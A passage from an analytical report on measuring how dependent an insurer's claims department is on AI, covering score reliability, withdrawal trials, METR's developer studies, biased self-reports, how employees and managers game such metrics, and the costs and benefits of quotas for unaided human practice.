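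Even if auditors always agreed, a team's score might change from month to month because of the claims it happened to receive. Peh and colleagues note that in tests of practical performance, how well people do on one task is only a weak guide to how well they do on another. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the teams. The insurer can estimate it by scoring every team in two similar months and correlating the results. If the correlation is 0.67, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the two months' average:

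2 × 0.67 ÷ (1 + 0.67) = 0.80

### Covering the decisions that matter

A repeatable score can still leave out much of what it should measure, a fault that psychologists call construct under-representation. To check for this, the insurer can ask people from claims, finance and IT, and a customer representative, to list the decisions the company could not do without, before they see what the score counts. Suppose they name 20 kinds of decision, including how to share out claims, how much to set aside for future payments and when to change the fraud rules. If the score counts only settlement decisions, it covers one of the 20. Settlements may be the most numerous, but changes to the fraud rules might be the first to stop in an outage.

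The opposite fault, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when something unrelated to dependence affects the score. For example, a team whose software keeps thorough logs may look more dependent than one with patchy logs just because more of its AI use is recorded.

### Agreement with other measures, and separation from AI use

A score that measures dependence should correlate more strongly with other evidence of dependence than with things that are merely related to it. Suppose the insurer finds that, across 40 teams, the score has a correlation of 0.45 with the output lost in a small withdrawal trial and 0.90 with the number of AI requests per adjuster. The score is then mainly a measure of AI use. The insurer should also check that the score isn't just measuring company size, since large companies tend to have both more AI tools and more spare staff.

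The evidence should come from different methods. Two scores calculated from the same logs will tend to agree even if the logs are wrong. Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics of AI research automation together, because no single one tracks it perfectly and some can make up for the weaknesses of others, though this only works if the metrics have different weaknesses.

Model quality is harder to separate from dependence, because losing a better model does more harm to an organisation. But a score could reflect only the model. Peh and colleagues analyse this problem for tests that allow AI. Candidates who can't do the human part of a task can submit the AI's answer, so their chance of success doesn't fall below the AI's success rate, which the paper calls the AI floor. If the floor is c and a person succeeds with probability P, the task gives only 1 − c/P times as much information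 about that person as it would if copying never worked.

At the insurer, the AI is right on 94% of claims, and adjusters working with it are right on 95%. For a claim with those odds, the fraction is 1 − 0.94 ÷ 0.95, or about 1%. A score based on results with the AI switched on would therefore contain almost no information about the adjusters.

*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these checks to a measure of individual reliance. Software records a person's keystrokes and screen, and a language model estimates the steps an average person would have taken to do each AI-assisted step unaided. A job that took 12 steps with AI and would have taken 20 without it scores (20 − 12) ÷ 20 = 0.4. Human judges found more than 85% of a sample of the estimated steps plausible.

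The researchers then gave 20 freelance developers one hour to build a web application and another 20 developers four hours. Earlier studies had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a good measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The average score was 0.45 in the one-hour group and 0.31 in the four-hour group, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.018). The difference in the fraction of code that came from AI was less clear (p = 0.072), and self-reported mental effort hardly differed.

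Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that their score is more sensitive than measures based on use. The evidence is weak, because one result fell just inside the usual 5% cut-off and the other just outside it. The share of steps in which developers used AI also differed between the groups, at 16.4% and 9.7% (p = 0.03), so a simple count might have distinguished them nearly as well.

### Predicting the loss from withdrawal

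To find out whether a score predicts dependence, somebody has to take the AI away and see who loses most. The insurer's 30 adjusters are too few for this, but a trade association could recruit 40 claims teams from several companies. It would take four steps:

1. Score every team before anyone knows the timetable.
2. Randomly assign each team one of ten weeks without AI, with four teams in each week.
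3. Compare each team's output in that week with its output in ordinary weeks, using the 36 teams that still have AI to allow for storms and holidays.
4. Correlate the scores with the losses.

The association has to choose the weeks at random, because managers would pick quiet ones. It also can't just compare teams that use AI with teams that have chosen not to. *Beyond Code* explains that such choices may reflect skill, motivation or the demands of the work, whereas a sudden loss of access affects everyone regardless of these factors.

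A measure of output should count finished work. Chen and Stratton found that AI agents increased the lines of code written at firms by 30%, but ruled out an increase of more than 12% in completed software tasks. For claims teams, the association should count correct settlements and record how long customers waited.

Suppose 40 teams show a correlation of 0.4 between score and loss. The 95% interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.63, so the score might be almost useless or quite a good guide. With 400 teams, the interval would narrow to about 0.31 to 0.48. Even a true correlation of 0.4 would account for only 16% of the variation in losses.

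Unreliable measurements also weaken the correlation. The expected correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the score has a reliability of 0.80 and a single week's loss has a reliability of 0.50, a true correlation of 0.63 would appear as 0.63 × √(0.80 × 0.50) = 0.40. A second week without AI would raise the reliability of the loss to 0.67 and the expected correlation to about 0.46.

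The association should also test whether a plain count of AI use predicts the losses as well as the score does. If the count had a correlation of 0.35 with the losses, there would be little reason to prefer the score, and 40 teams would be too few to tell which predicted better.

The study would be disruptive. If each team normally settles 500 claims a week and loses 40% of its output without AI, the 40 withdrawal weeks would delay 40 × 200 = 8,000 claims. Adding a second week to each withdrawal would double that. The result would also apply only to losing AI for about a week.

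This burden would fall mostly on customers who never agreed to take part. The association should exclude urgent claims and, as in a withdrawal drill, set a rule for stopping early. Staff need protection too. Oh and colleagues studied ten people who went four days without language models. They had approval from a university ethics board and told participants in advance that they could quit at any time. Refusing a manager may be harder than refusing a researcher, so companies should promise not to use the results in appraisals. However, if the teams that struggle most drop out, the study loses its most informative cases. The association should keep recording the output of any team that goes back to its AI early, and report those teams' results separately.

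Teams also affect one another. Suppose a team without AI falls 100 claims short and a neighbouring team takes on 60 of them. The first team's figures show a loss of 100, but the company has lost only 40. If the neighbours neglect their own claims to help, they also become a poor comparison. The association could avoid this by withdrawing AI from a whole office at once, but 40 teams in ten offices would then provide only ten independent cases.

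Evidence is mixed on how much colleagues' access to AI matters. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a trial of Microsoft's office assistant, found no effect on time spent in meetings, but suggests the result might differ if workers' colleagues also had access. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) found few differences for workers who had more close colleagues with Copilot. Adjusters who share a queue of claims probably affect one another more than office workers who share meetings.

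### METR's trials of software developers

METR's experience shows how hard it has become to compare people working with and without AI. In early 2025, it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

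AI tools have improved so much that the slowdown found in the trial is out of date, but the trial still shows how measures can mislead. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reports that developers in the trial also added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code when they could use AI. A company that judged by lines of code, or by asking its developers, would have concluded that AI was speeding up their work when it was slowing it down.

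METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (95% interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). But it considered the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

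The missing developers and tasks were probably the ones that benefited most from AI, so METR believes the true speed-up was larger. The first trial may have had the same problem to some extent. One of its participants also withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*).

A withdrawal study would underestimate dependence for the same reason if teams could choose when to take part or which work to include. METR's proposed remedies include set tasks, higher pay, and shorter, more intensive experiments. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, avoids asking anyone to work without AI. All participants spent eight hours speeding up the same program, some with Fable 5 and others with the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's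 final result after about 4.4 hours. This design can estimate how much people would lose by switching to an older model, but not by working without AI.

### Asking people instead

Asking staff how much they would lose without AI would be far cheaper, but they may overestimate it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and, depending on the wording, producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Most people's answers were reasonably consistent, but METR had few ways to check whether they were accurate. It looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

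Survey respondents also said how much pay they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median was 29% of salary. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because most of the value of the tools goes to employers. For future surveys, it suggests making the question real by taking AI away from some respondents for a month, which would be close to a withdrawal study.

People also misjudge simpler things, such as how much time AI saves them and what they use it for. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied 2,691 people using tasks that took less than five minutes, such as naming five Olympic medallists. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. They said they would prefer to use AI for 33% of the tasks, but those who did the tasks used it for 47%. Different people made the predictions and did the tasks, so the study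 shows the average error but not how wrong any individual was. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's answers with their own chat histories and found that only 12 of 52 correctly identified what they most often used AI for.

The insurer couldn't correct for such errors by subtracting a fixed amount, because they go in both directions. Developers in METR's study and participants in Yu and colleagues' study overestimated how much time AI saved them, which would overstate their dependence. Oh and colleagues' participants often underestimated how long their work would take without AI, which would understate it.

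Differences between teams can also come from the survey itself. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) collected 98 usable records from eleven teams at a software organisation. One team's form described the answer options differently from the others'. The organisation commissioned the study and employed the interviewer, which may have influenced what people admitted. A ranking of the teams might partly reflect the difference in forms and how much people trusted the interviewer.

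That trust matters because many workers hide their use of AI. In *The Fabricated Front* (2026), workers describe hiding it from managers but discussing it openly with colleagues. One person had AI do all the work on a database design, and colleagues now come to that person for expertise. An employer unaware of this would overestimate how much its staff know. These are individual accounts, so they don't show how common such cases are. Participants in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) also worried that colleagues would judge them for using AI.

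Researchers can look for under-reporting by asking people about others' AI use as well as their own. *Underreporting of AI use* asked 338 university students about their own use and that of their peers, and found a significant gap of 30 percentage points. The broadcaster KQED points out that this could mean students hid their own use, overestimated everyone else's, or both. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the presenter suggests that the bias might reverse at work, with staff over-reporting AI use where their employer wants more of it. Alex Imas, one of the researchers, agrees that the context matters.

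Measuring reliance openly can change it. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers followed an AI's recommendations about 14% less often when a human resources evaluator could see how much they relied on it. If an insurer showed managers each adjuster's reliance score, the scores might fall without any adjuster becoming better at working alone.

### Whether any measure has passed

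No measure of an organisation's dependence on AI appears to have been tested in a study like the one with 40 teams. *PAUSE* (2026) lists several validated questionnaires, including an AI Dependence Scale and one for secondary-school students, but these are for individuals.

Oh and colleagues' study included both a dependence score and a withdrawal of language models. They selected participants using a part of the LLM-D12 questionnaire that is scored from 6 to 36. The participant with the highest score, 30, used language models 11 to 15 times a day, while the one with the lowest, 16, used them more than 20 times a day. The questionnaire therefore seems to measure something other than frequency of use. But the researchers did not test whether people with higher scores lost more from the withdrawal, and ten participants would have been too few to show this.

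The best evidence that a measure can predict a loss of performance without AI comes from how individuals use it. In one of the experiments by Liu and colleagues, participants who had asked a chatbot for direct answers solved 65% of the problems after losing it, fewer than any other group, although all the groups had started at about the same level. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a similar pattern in a study of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes. Those who had used an assistant to explain concepts gained most on an unaided test, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once it was gone. People chose how to use the AI, so neither study proves that how they used it caused the difference. That matters less here, because a type of use can predict a loss without causing it. But both studies tested individuals on short tasks, and nobody has shown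 that the same measure would work for a claims department.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested how well developers understood the programs they had just built, but never took the AI away. Across all 40 developers, a higher offloading score went with slightly worse understanding, a correlation of −0.15 that could easily be due to chance. The correlation strengthened to −0.44 when they left out a group with high offloading scores and good understanding, but they had identified that group by looking at the results.

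Unplanned outages could provide a less disruptive test, because the association wouldn't have to take AI away from anybody. If the 40 teams had already recorded their scores when a supplier failed, the association could compare the scores with each team's losses. All the teams would lose AI in the same week, so a storm that week could distort the average loss, but the association could still see whether the high-scoring teams lost more than the others. Each team would need a dated score and several months of weekly output figures from before the outage.

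## How the numbers can be gamed

A score that predicts in a trial how much a company loses when its AI is withdrawn may stop predicting that loss once directors use the score to judge managers. Managers then benefit from a better score even if the company depends on its AI as much as before.

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in work on British monetary policy, where the government set targets for the money supply to try to control inflation. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in the English health service, quotes his conclusion that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". The more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

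The psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim in the 1970s. He argued that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it monitors. Under Goodhart's law, the insurer's AI-free share would no longer show how much practice staff were getting. If Campbell was right, adjusters would also spend time splitting files into extra decisions instead of settling claims.

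### Honest mistakes and deliberate gaming

Some wrong figures are honest mistakes. A 2001 investigation by the UK's National Audit Office, cited by Bevan and Hood, found that nine health service trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the adjustments came from junior staff following an established but incorrect procedure, which training would fix, but others looked like deliberate manipulation, which it would not.

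People seldom record that they meant to game a measure, but timing can help distinguish gaming from honest error. If the insurer's adjusters are just forgetting to log AI summaries, they were probably forgetting before anyone set a target. The bonus is the more likely cause if the number of unlogged summaries doubles in the month after the AI-free share starts to count towards a manager's bonus. An inflated share is weaker evidence of gaming, because forgetting to log AI use always inflates it too.

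Bevan and Hood distinguish "honest triers", who don't advertise their failures but don't fiddle the data, from "reactive gamers", who broadly share the organisation's goals but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. They warn that honest triers may become gamers when they learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. For example, an adjuster who logs every use of AI and comes last in the department's ranking might soon start under-reporting it.

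### The cheapest way to improve each measure

The AI-free share is the easiest measure to game, because staff can raise it without changing how they settle a single claim. Suppose that they log each of the 400 untouched claims as five decisions, one for each step in settling it. They go on logging the other 9,600 claims as one decision each. The strictest share then changes as follows:

before: 400 ÷ 10,000 = 4%

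after: (5 × 400) ÷ (5 × 400 + 9,600) = 2,000 ÷ 11,600 ≈ 17%

If they split all 10,000 claims in the same way, the share would still be 4%.

An organisation can also raise its AI-free share by counting trivial decisions. If staff log 2,000 extra choices that they make alone, such as which standard letter to send, the share rises from 4% to 2,400 ÷ 12,000 = 20%. Relabelling takes even less effort. A manager who reclassifies the AI that sorts and summarises files as "search software" moves 600 claims into the AI-free row, which raises the share from 4% to 10%.

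Adjusters could produce the same 10% by pasting those 600 files into chatbots on their own phones instead of using the company's summarising tool. This is the most harmful method, because the insurer loses its record of the AI use and its customers' details leave the company. Many employees already hide their use of AI, and a target would give them another reason to.

Gaming the accuracy ratio takes more planning, but nobody has to falsify an answer. The table shows the results of the blind paired test, then how they change if a manager alters one condition at a time.

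| Test | People | AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random claims, all adjusters, current model | 88% | 94% | 0.94 |
| Simple claims only | 92% | 96% | 0.96 |
| Experienced adjusters only | 90% | 94% | 0.96 |
| An older, weaker model | 88% | 88% | 1.00 |

Changing the model has the largest effect here, and a reader who sees only the ratio can't detect the change. A manager who made all three changes could well report that people were more accurate than the AI.

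Insurance adjusters can meet a target for overriding the AI by rejecting its recommendations at random, even though almost all of the rejected ones would be correct. An adjuster who didn't want to harm customers could instead change a recommended payment of £500 to £499. The software would record an override, although the payment had hardly changed.

The drift rate depends on two test scores, so staff can improve it by deliberately doing badly on the first test. For example, adjusters who could score 88% might score only 84%. If they then score 85% two years later, their drift rate is +0.5 points a year instead of −1.5.

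Advance notice makes a withdrawal drill much easier to pass. If managers add 15 equally fast adjusters from another company in the group to the insurer's own 30 for the month of the drill, retained capacity rises from 35% to about 53%. Even without the extra adjusters, clearing 1,000 claims from the usual work in progress beforehand means the backlog would take 14 days to reach its limit instead of nine. English hospitals did something similar when the government measured waiting times in their emergency departments. Bevan and Hood cite British Medical Association surveys in which doctors reported that hospitals had widely brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for the measurement period.

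Managers may also have a reason to hide good results. If the organisation bases next year's target on this year's figure, the manager of a branch that could retain 60% of its capacity without AI may prefer to show 45%. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Bevan and Hood quote a 1958 remark about Soviet factories: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

### Incentives to look more automated

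So far the insurer's managers have wanted to look less dependent on AI, perhaps to reassure a regulator or customers who want a person to read their claims. A company raising money may want to look more automated. The insurer could truthfully tell customers that people make the final decision on 30% of claims, and tell investors that AI decides or recommends the outcome of 90%.

A pass mark for automation, such as the one Mairittha and colleagues propose for AI products, strengthens the second incentive. The first stage of their test counts the share of decisions on which the AI's confidence exceeds a threshold, but they don't say what the threshold should be, so a company could pass this stage by setting a low one. The second stage, a blind comparison with people's answers, is harder to game.

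*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), a press release from the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarises the indictment of Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. The app offered to complete purchases on any shopping website with a single tap. Prosecutors allege that Saniger told investors AI did this without human intervention, except in unusual cases, and that he raised more than $40 million partly through such claims.

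According to the indictment, the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. Nate had a dashboard showing the rate, but Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and described the data as a trade secret. The indictment also alleges that Saniger had staff put investors' orders first to avoid suspicion, CBS News reported. If so, investors who tested the app got better service than ordinary customers.

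Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the allegations. *The First Real Test* (2026), a June briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, described the criminal case and a parallel civil case as still in their early stages. Pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September 2026, and a status conference was set for 5 November. The firm considers the criminal case the first about false AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement.

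### Leaderboards for AI use

Employees can inflate AI use too. In 2026, several technology companies ranked staff internally by how much AI they used, often measured in tokens. A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which covered about 85,000 workers. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The Decoder reported that some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard came down two days after the press wrote about it, and Meta told Fortune (2026) that the employee chose to remove it without being asked by the company.

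Amazon's Kirorank ranking scored activity on its software development platform. Some staff had AI agents do pointless tasks to climb the ranking, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Amazon withdrew it, and Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly said it was well intentioned but had created extra costs.

Amazon had told employees that their token use would not affect their performance reviews, but Roytburg reports that several still worried that managers were watching the figures. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* quotes an employee who deliberately inflated their ranking after being criticised in a performance review for using AI too little. Amazon disputed parts of the account.

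These reports rely largely on unnamed employees, and they don't show what share of the tokens was wasted. The rankings may have persuaded some people to try useful tools. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, criticised the incentive but said that most people won't change how they work without one. Readers of a figure for AI use should still ask whether the company was rewarding use at the time. For example, agents left running overnight would raise a count of agent-workdays, although nobody would miss their work.

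### What gaming looked like in ambulance data

English ambulance services show what gaming can look like in the data. From 1996, their target was to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some services managed only 40% in 1999–2000. The government then made the target a key part of each service's published star rating, and poor ratings put managers at greater risk of losing their jobs. By the end of 2002–03, even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

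Some of the improvement in ambulance response times came from altering the records. If a service records its times honestly, a graph of them should decline fairly smoothly across the eight-minute mark, with some random variation. Bevan and Hood show a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified times between eight and nine minutes as less than eight. An inspectorate found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance trusts.

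Services could also change which calls counted. The share of emergency calls they classed as category A ranged from less than 10% to more than 50%. Differences between patients alone can't easily explain such a range, but it doesn't prove gaming either, because the definition was ambiguous. It was also unclear when the clock started.

An insurer can look for spikes in the number of claims just below a limit. Suppose it requires an adjuster to decide every claim above £5,000. If the AI settles about 30 claims in each £100 band below £4,900 but 90 between £4,900 and £5,000, somebody may be trimming claims to keep them automated. Customers who have heard about the limit could produce the same pattern, so the insurer would need to read the files before accusing anyone.

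A second source can reveal discrepancies that don't produce a spike. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but in a survey only 77% of patients said they had. Patients may misremember, though probably not often enough to explain a 19-point gap. The insurer could ask a sample of customers whether they had dealt with a person, and compare their answers with its records.

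A target may do the most harm to the work it leaves out. One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count. According to a parliamentary report cited by Bevan and Hood, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. If the insurer rewarded adjusters for settling claims without AI, the adjusters might choose the quickest claims and leave a disputed injury claim waiting.

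### Countermeasures and their limits

Unannounced checks are harder to prepare for. Bevan and Hood recommend publishing the method in advance but withholding the details until the measurement is over. They compare this with speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are working. The insurer could tell its managers that a drill will take place this year and have somebody outside the claims department draw the date by lot. A few people would still need to know the date to protect urgent claims, and they might tell others.

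In-person visits can also uncover things the figures don't show. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the US and Australia, where inspectors rarely left without a useful tip-off from staff. An adjuster who would never report a colleague in writing might mention over coffee that everyone has a chatbot open on their phone.

Fixed definitions prevent the simplest tricks. The insurer should write down what counts as a decision before it starts counting, and after any change it should publish the figure under both the old and the new rules for a year. If a rule change raised the figure from 4% to 17%, readers would then see that it was still 4% under the old rules. However, a precise definition also makes it easier to find loopholes. If the rule counts summaries but not search results, a supplier can redesign its summary as a search result with three long sentences under it.

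Outside auditors are useful only if they have no stake in the result. In the Soviet Union, the officials who supervised factories wanted the same good figures as the managers, so they often tolerated or even encouraged gaming. The English health service had many inspectors, but nobody systematically audited the data behind the ratings. Auditors spot-checked 41 hospital trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

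Auditors also have to choose their own evidence. Investors in Nate asked about its automation during due diligence, and Saniger allegedly gave them false answers. Anonymous test orders and a payroll review would have been harder to prepare for. Payroll is a good check on any claim of automation because people who secretly do the work usually have to be paid. In the case study by Mairittha and colleagues, human time made up more than 90% of the resources the older system used for decisions.

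Another protection is to publish each measure with a second one that the same trick would leave unchanged or make worse.

| Measure | What to publish with it | What this would expose |
|---|---|---|
| AI-free share | Number of claims and hours spent on them | Splitting claims or adding trivial decisions |
| Accuracy ratio | Results by type of claim, who took the test and the model version | Easy cases, selected staff or a weak model |
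| Override rate | Seeded errors caught and correct recommendations rejected | Random or trivial overrides |
| Retained capacity | Staffing and backlog before, during and after the drill | Borrowed staff or a cleared backlog |

If the AI-free share rose to 17% while staff still handled 400 claims in the same number of hours, the rise would clearly come from how the claims were counted. Comparing figures in pairs can't expose everything, though. Bevan and Hood cite an economic model by Holmström and Milgrom (1991), which implies that indicators that miss important parts of the job can't prevent serious distortion, whether they are few and good or many and poor. For instance, if staff used AI privately, every figure in the first row would look normal, except possibly the hours.

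Employees have less reason to game a measure that doesn't affect their pay. But on the Meta leaderboard, a public ranking and titles such as "Token Legend" seem to have been enough to encourage gaming without a bonus. At Amazon, not everyone believed the company's assurance about performance reviews. The insurer might do better to report results for whole departments and give managers no individual scores.

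### Whether to set a target at all

A number may be most useful when nobody has a reason to change it, which is the case against setting any target. Bevan and Hood illustrate this with Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. Statistical monitoring of death rates, applied to historical data, would have identified him in 1988. But if he had known the threshold, they argue, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it. The insurer could likewise use the AI-free share to detect that something had changed, provided the directors investigated changes in the share rather than rewarding them.

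The argument for holding managers to account for dependence is that they will otherwise neglect it. Savings from AI appear in the accounts every month, but the loss of a fallback may not appear until an outage. The English health service had long waits for decades before it introduced star ratings, which attached penalties to waiting times. By March 2003, according to official figures, hardly any patients in England were waiting more than 12 months for planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on waiting lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The other three countries also recorded waiting times but didn't attach the same ratings and penalties to them, which suggests that measurement alone may not be enough to change what managers do.

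The comparison isn't conclusive, because England's figures came partly from trusts that had a reason to distort them. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine, but they recommend repairing the system rather than abandoning it. Bevan later argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) that targets had brought real improvements in care. James Gubb disagreed, and thought they had diverted attention from underlying problems.

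A London School of Economics summary of Bevan's research offers a way to choose between the two positions. Targets with penalties can work where they measure something important that people can't easily manipulate, but they may backfire where the number is only a proxy. The summary puts ambulance response times in the first group, which seems generous given how many services altered them. The insurer's AI-free share is plainly a proxy, so directors should use it only to prompt questions. Retained capacity is a better candidate for a target, because when it is measured in an unannounced drill with staffing recorded, the main way to improve it is to have more people who can do the work or a simpler way of doing it by hand.

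## Setting a threshold and counting its cost

Before the insurer's directors set a target, they have to decide what level would be enough. One proposal is a quota requiring staff to make a fixed share of decisions without AI. This would keep them in practice, but it would also lead to more wrong decisions if the AI is more accurate than they are.

### The cost of a quota

Suppose the insurer takes 2,000 of the 7,000 claims that its AI settles alone each month and gives them to adjusters working without AI. The AI is right on 94% of claims and the adjusters on 88%, so wrong decisions on these claims rise from 120 to 240 a month, which adds 1,440 mistakes a year. In return, the strictest AI-free share rises from 4% to 24%.

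The insurer would also need more adjusters to settle 5,000 claims a month instead of 3,000. At the drill's pace of about 117 claims each, that would take 43 adjusters, 13 more than the insurer employs.

The number of added mistakes depends on which claims the insurer moves to adjusters. Adjusters are 92% accurate on simple claims and the AI is 96% accurate, so moving only simple claims would add 80 mistakes, but staff would get little practice with disputes. The insurer could instead hide the AI's recommendations on the 2,000 claims that adjusters already decide. It might then need no new staff, but adjusters' accuracy would fall from 95% with AI to 88% without it, adding 140 mistakes. With or without a quota, the insurer should give adjusters any claims on which they are more accurate than the AI.

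### The value of retained skill

The directors can compare the extra mistakes the quota causes with those it would prevent in an outage. Suppose unaided accuracy would fall to 85% without the quota but stay at 88% with it. The current staff settle 3,500 claims a month without AI, so the quota would prevent 105 mistakes in a month-long outage. In a year with one such outage, it would cause 1,320 extra mistakes during the other 11 months. To break even, the quota would have to prevent a fall in accuracy of about 38 percentage points, much larger than the fall the colonoscopy studies found, even in relative terms.

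Skill is also useful while the AI is working. If adjusters without practice caught only 50% of the AI's wrong recommendations instead of 65%, another 18 mistakes a month would reach customers. Including these, the quota would prevent about 300 mistakes a year, a benefit still far below its cost.

In an outage, the 13 extra adjusters would make more difference than the practice. With them, 43 people could settle 5,000 claims a month instead of 3,500, so 1,500 fewer customers would be waiting after a month. But the extra adjusters would bring the same benefit if they kept in practice in other ways.

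These calculations include skill only as protection against the AI's failures. Someone might accept more mistakes to keep people in control of how claims are settled, and counting errors can't show whether they would be right to.

### Who bears the mistakes

If half of the 120 extra mistakes are overpayments, the insurer bears the cost of those. The other 60 mistakes leave customers with less than the insurer owes them, or nothing. These customers lose money because of practice that mainly benefits people who make a claim during a future outage.

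Leaving the decision entirely to the insurer risks the opposite problem, too little practice, because the insurer pays for all of the practice but bears only part of the harm from mistakes. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. If the organisation bears all the harm from missed errors, it maintains enough skill for staff to catch 50% of them when the checker first fails. If it bears only 30% of the harm, they catch 23%.

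### Cheaper ways to keep in practice

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the easiest of three related harms to address, at least in principle, because the remedy is to restore the lost practice. But adjusters can get that practice without sending customers decisions that no AI has checked.

One way is to have adjusters decide before they see the AI's answer. If the insurer did this for all 2,000 claims that now come with a recommendation, each adjuster would make about 67 unaided judgements a month, and the AI could still correct a mistake before it reached the customer. At five extra minutes per claim, this would take about 167 hours a month, roughly one adjuster's working time. None of these claims would count towards the AI-free share, so a quota based on that share would exclude some of the least time-consuming practice available.

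If adjusters decide before they see the AI's recommendation, the insurer also gets a regular measure of their skill. The experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* recorded workers' choices before and after they saw the AI's recommendation, which gives both their accuracy without the AI and what the AI added. The insurer should score the first answers, because adjusters may otherwise put little effort into them, knowing that the AI's recommendation will follow.

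It isn't clear how much skill this arrangement preserves. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* calls for experiments that directly vary people's opportunities to learn. *When Should AI Follow?* (2025) found in simulations that having a person start and an AI follow worked better than the reverse order when the person was highly skilled. The simulations concern searching for solutions rather than judging claims, but they suggest that having adjusters decide first may become less valuable if their skill has already declined.

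Simulated cases avoid the risk to customers. Adjusters settle closed claims with known answers and learn straight away what they got wrong. The insurer can include rare claims that an adjuster might not see for years. Ten simulated claims per adjuster each month would total 300 and take the time of between two and three full-time staff. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. They add that organisations still have to check whether exercises cover the range of cases in real work.

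With rotation, a few adjusters at a time work without AI. If three of the 30 do so each month, about 200 claims get no AI recommendation, which adds roughly 14 mistakes. Each adjuster practises for one month in ten, including running the manual process, but skills may fade in the nine months between.

| Method | Practice claims a month | Extra mistakes a month | Extra staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
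| Move 2,000 automated claims to unaided adjusters | 2,000 | 120 | 13 adjusters |
| Decide first, then see the AI's answer | 2,000 | Few or none | About 1 adjuster |
| Ten simulated claims per adjuster | 300 | None | 2 to 3 adjusters |
| Three adjusters a month without AI | 200 | 14 | Little |

The insurer also has to choose who practises. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that can involve workers more in tasks that AI does better than they do, which lowers output now but builds skill for later. If workers can't leave, the firm involves its least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn. If workers can choose employers partly for the skills a job teaches, the firm may focus on its more skilled workers instead. These results depend on assumptions about how people learn, which the insurer could test by comparing how much junior and senior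 adjusters improve.

Singh and colleagues also list practices that institutions already use, such as requiring people to handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI. This is a quota too, but a temporary one for newcomers, whose decisions a senior colleague could check.

### Working back from an outage

Nobody seems to know how many claims a month an adjuster needs to settle without AI to stay competent, so the insurer can start from the outage it wants to survive. Suppose the directors want to get through 19 days without AI, the length of the Anthropic withdrawal in June, and still keep the backlog under 2,000 claims. The backlog can then grow by 105 claims a day. Since 333 arrive each day, staff have to settle 228 a day, or about 6,840 a month, which takes 59 adjusters.

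Gan and Gan apply similar reasoning to the skill of finding errors. They measure it with d′, a standard index of how well people tell good cases from bad:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct cases rejected)

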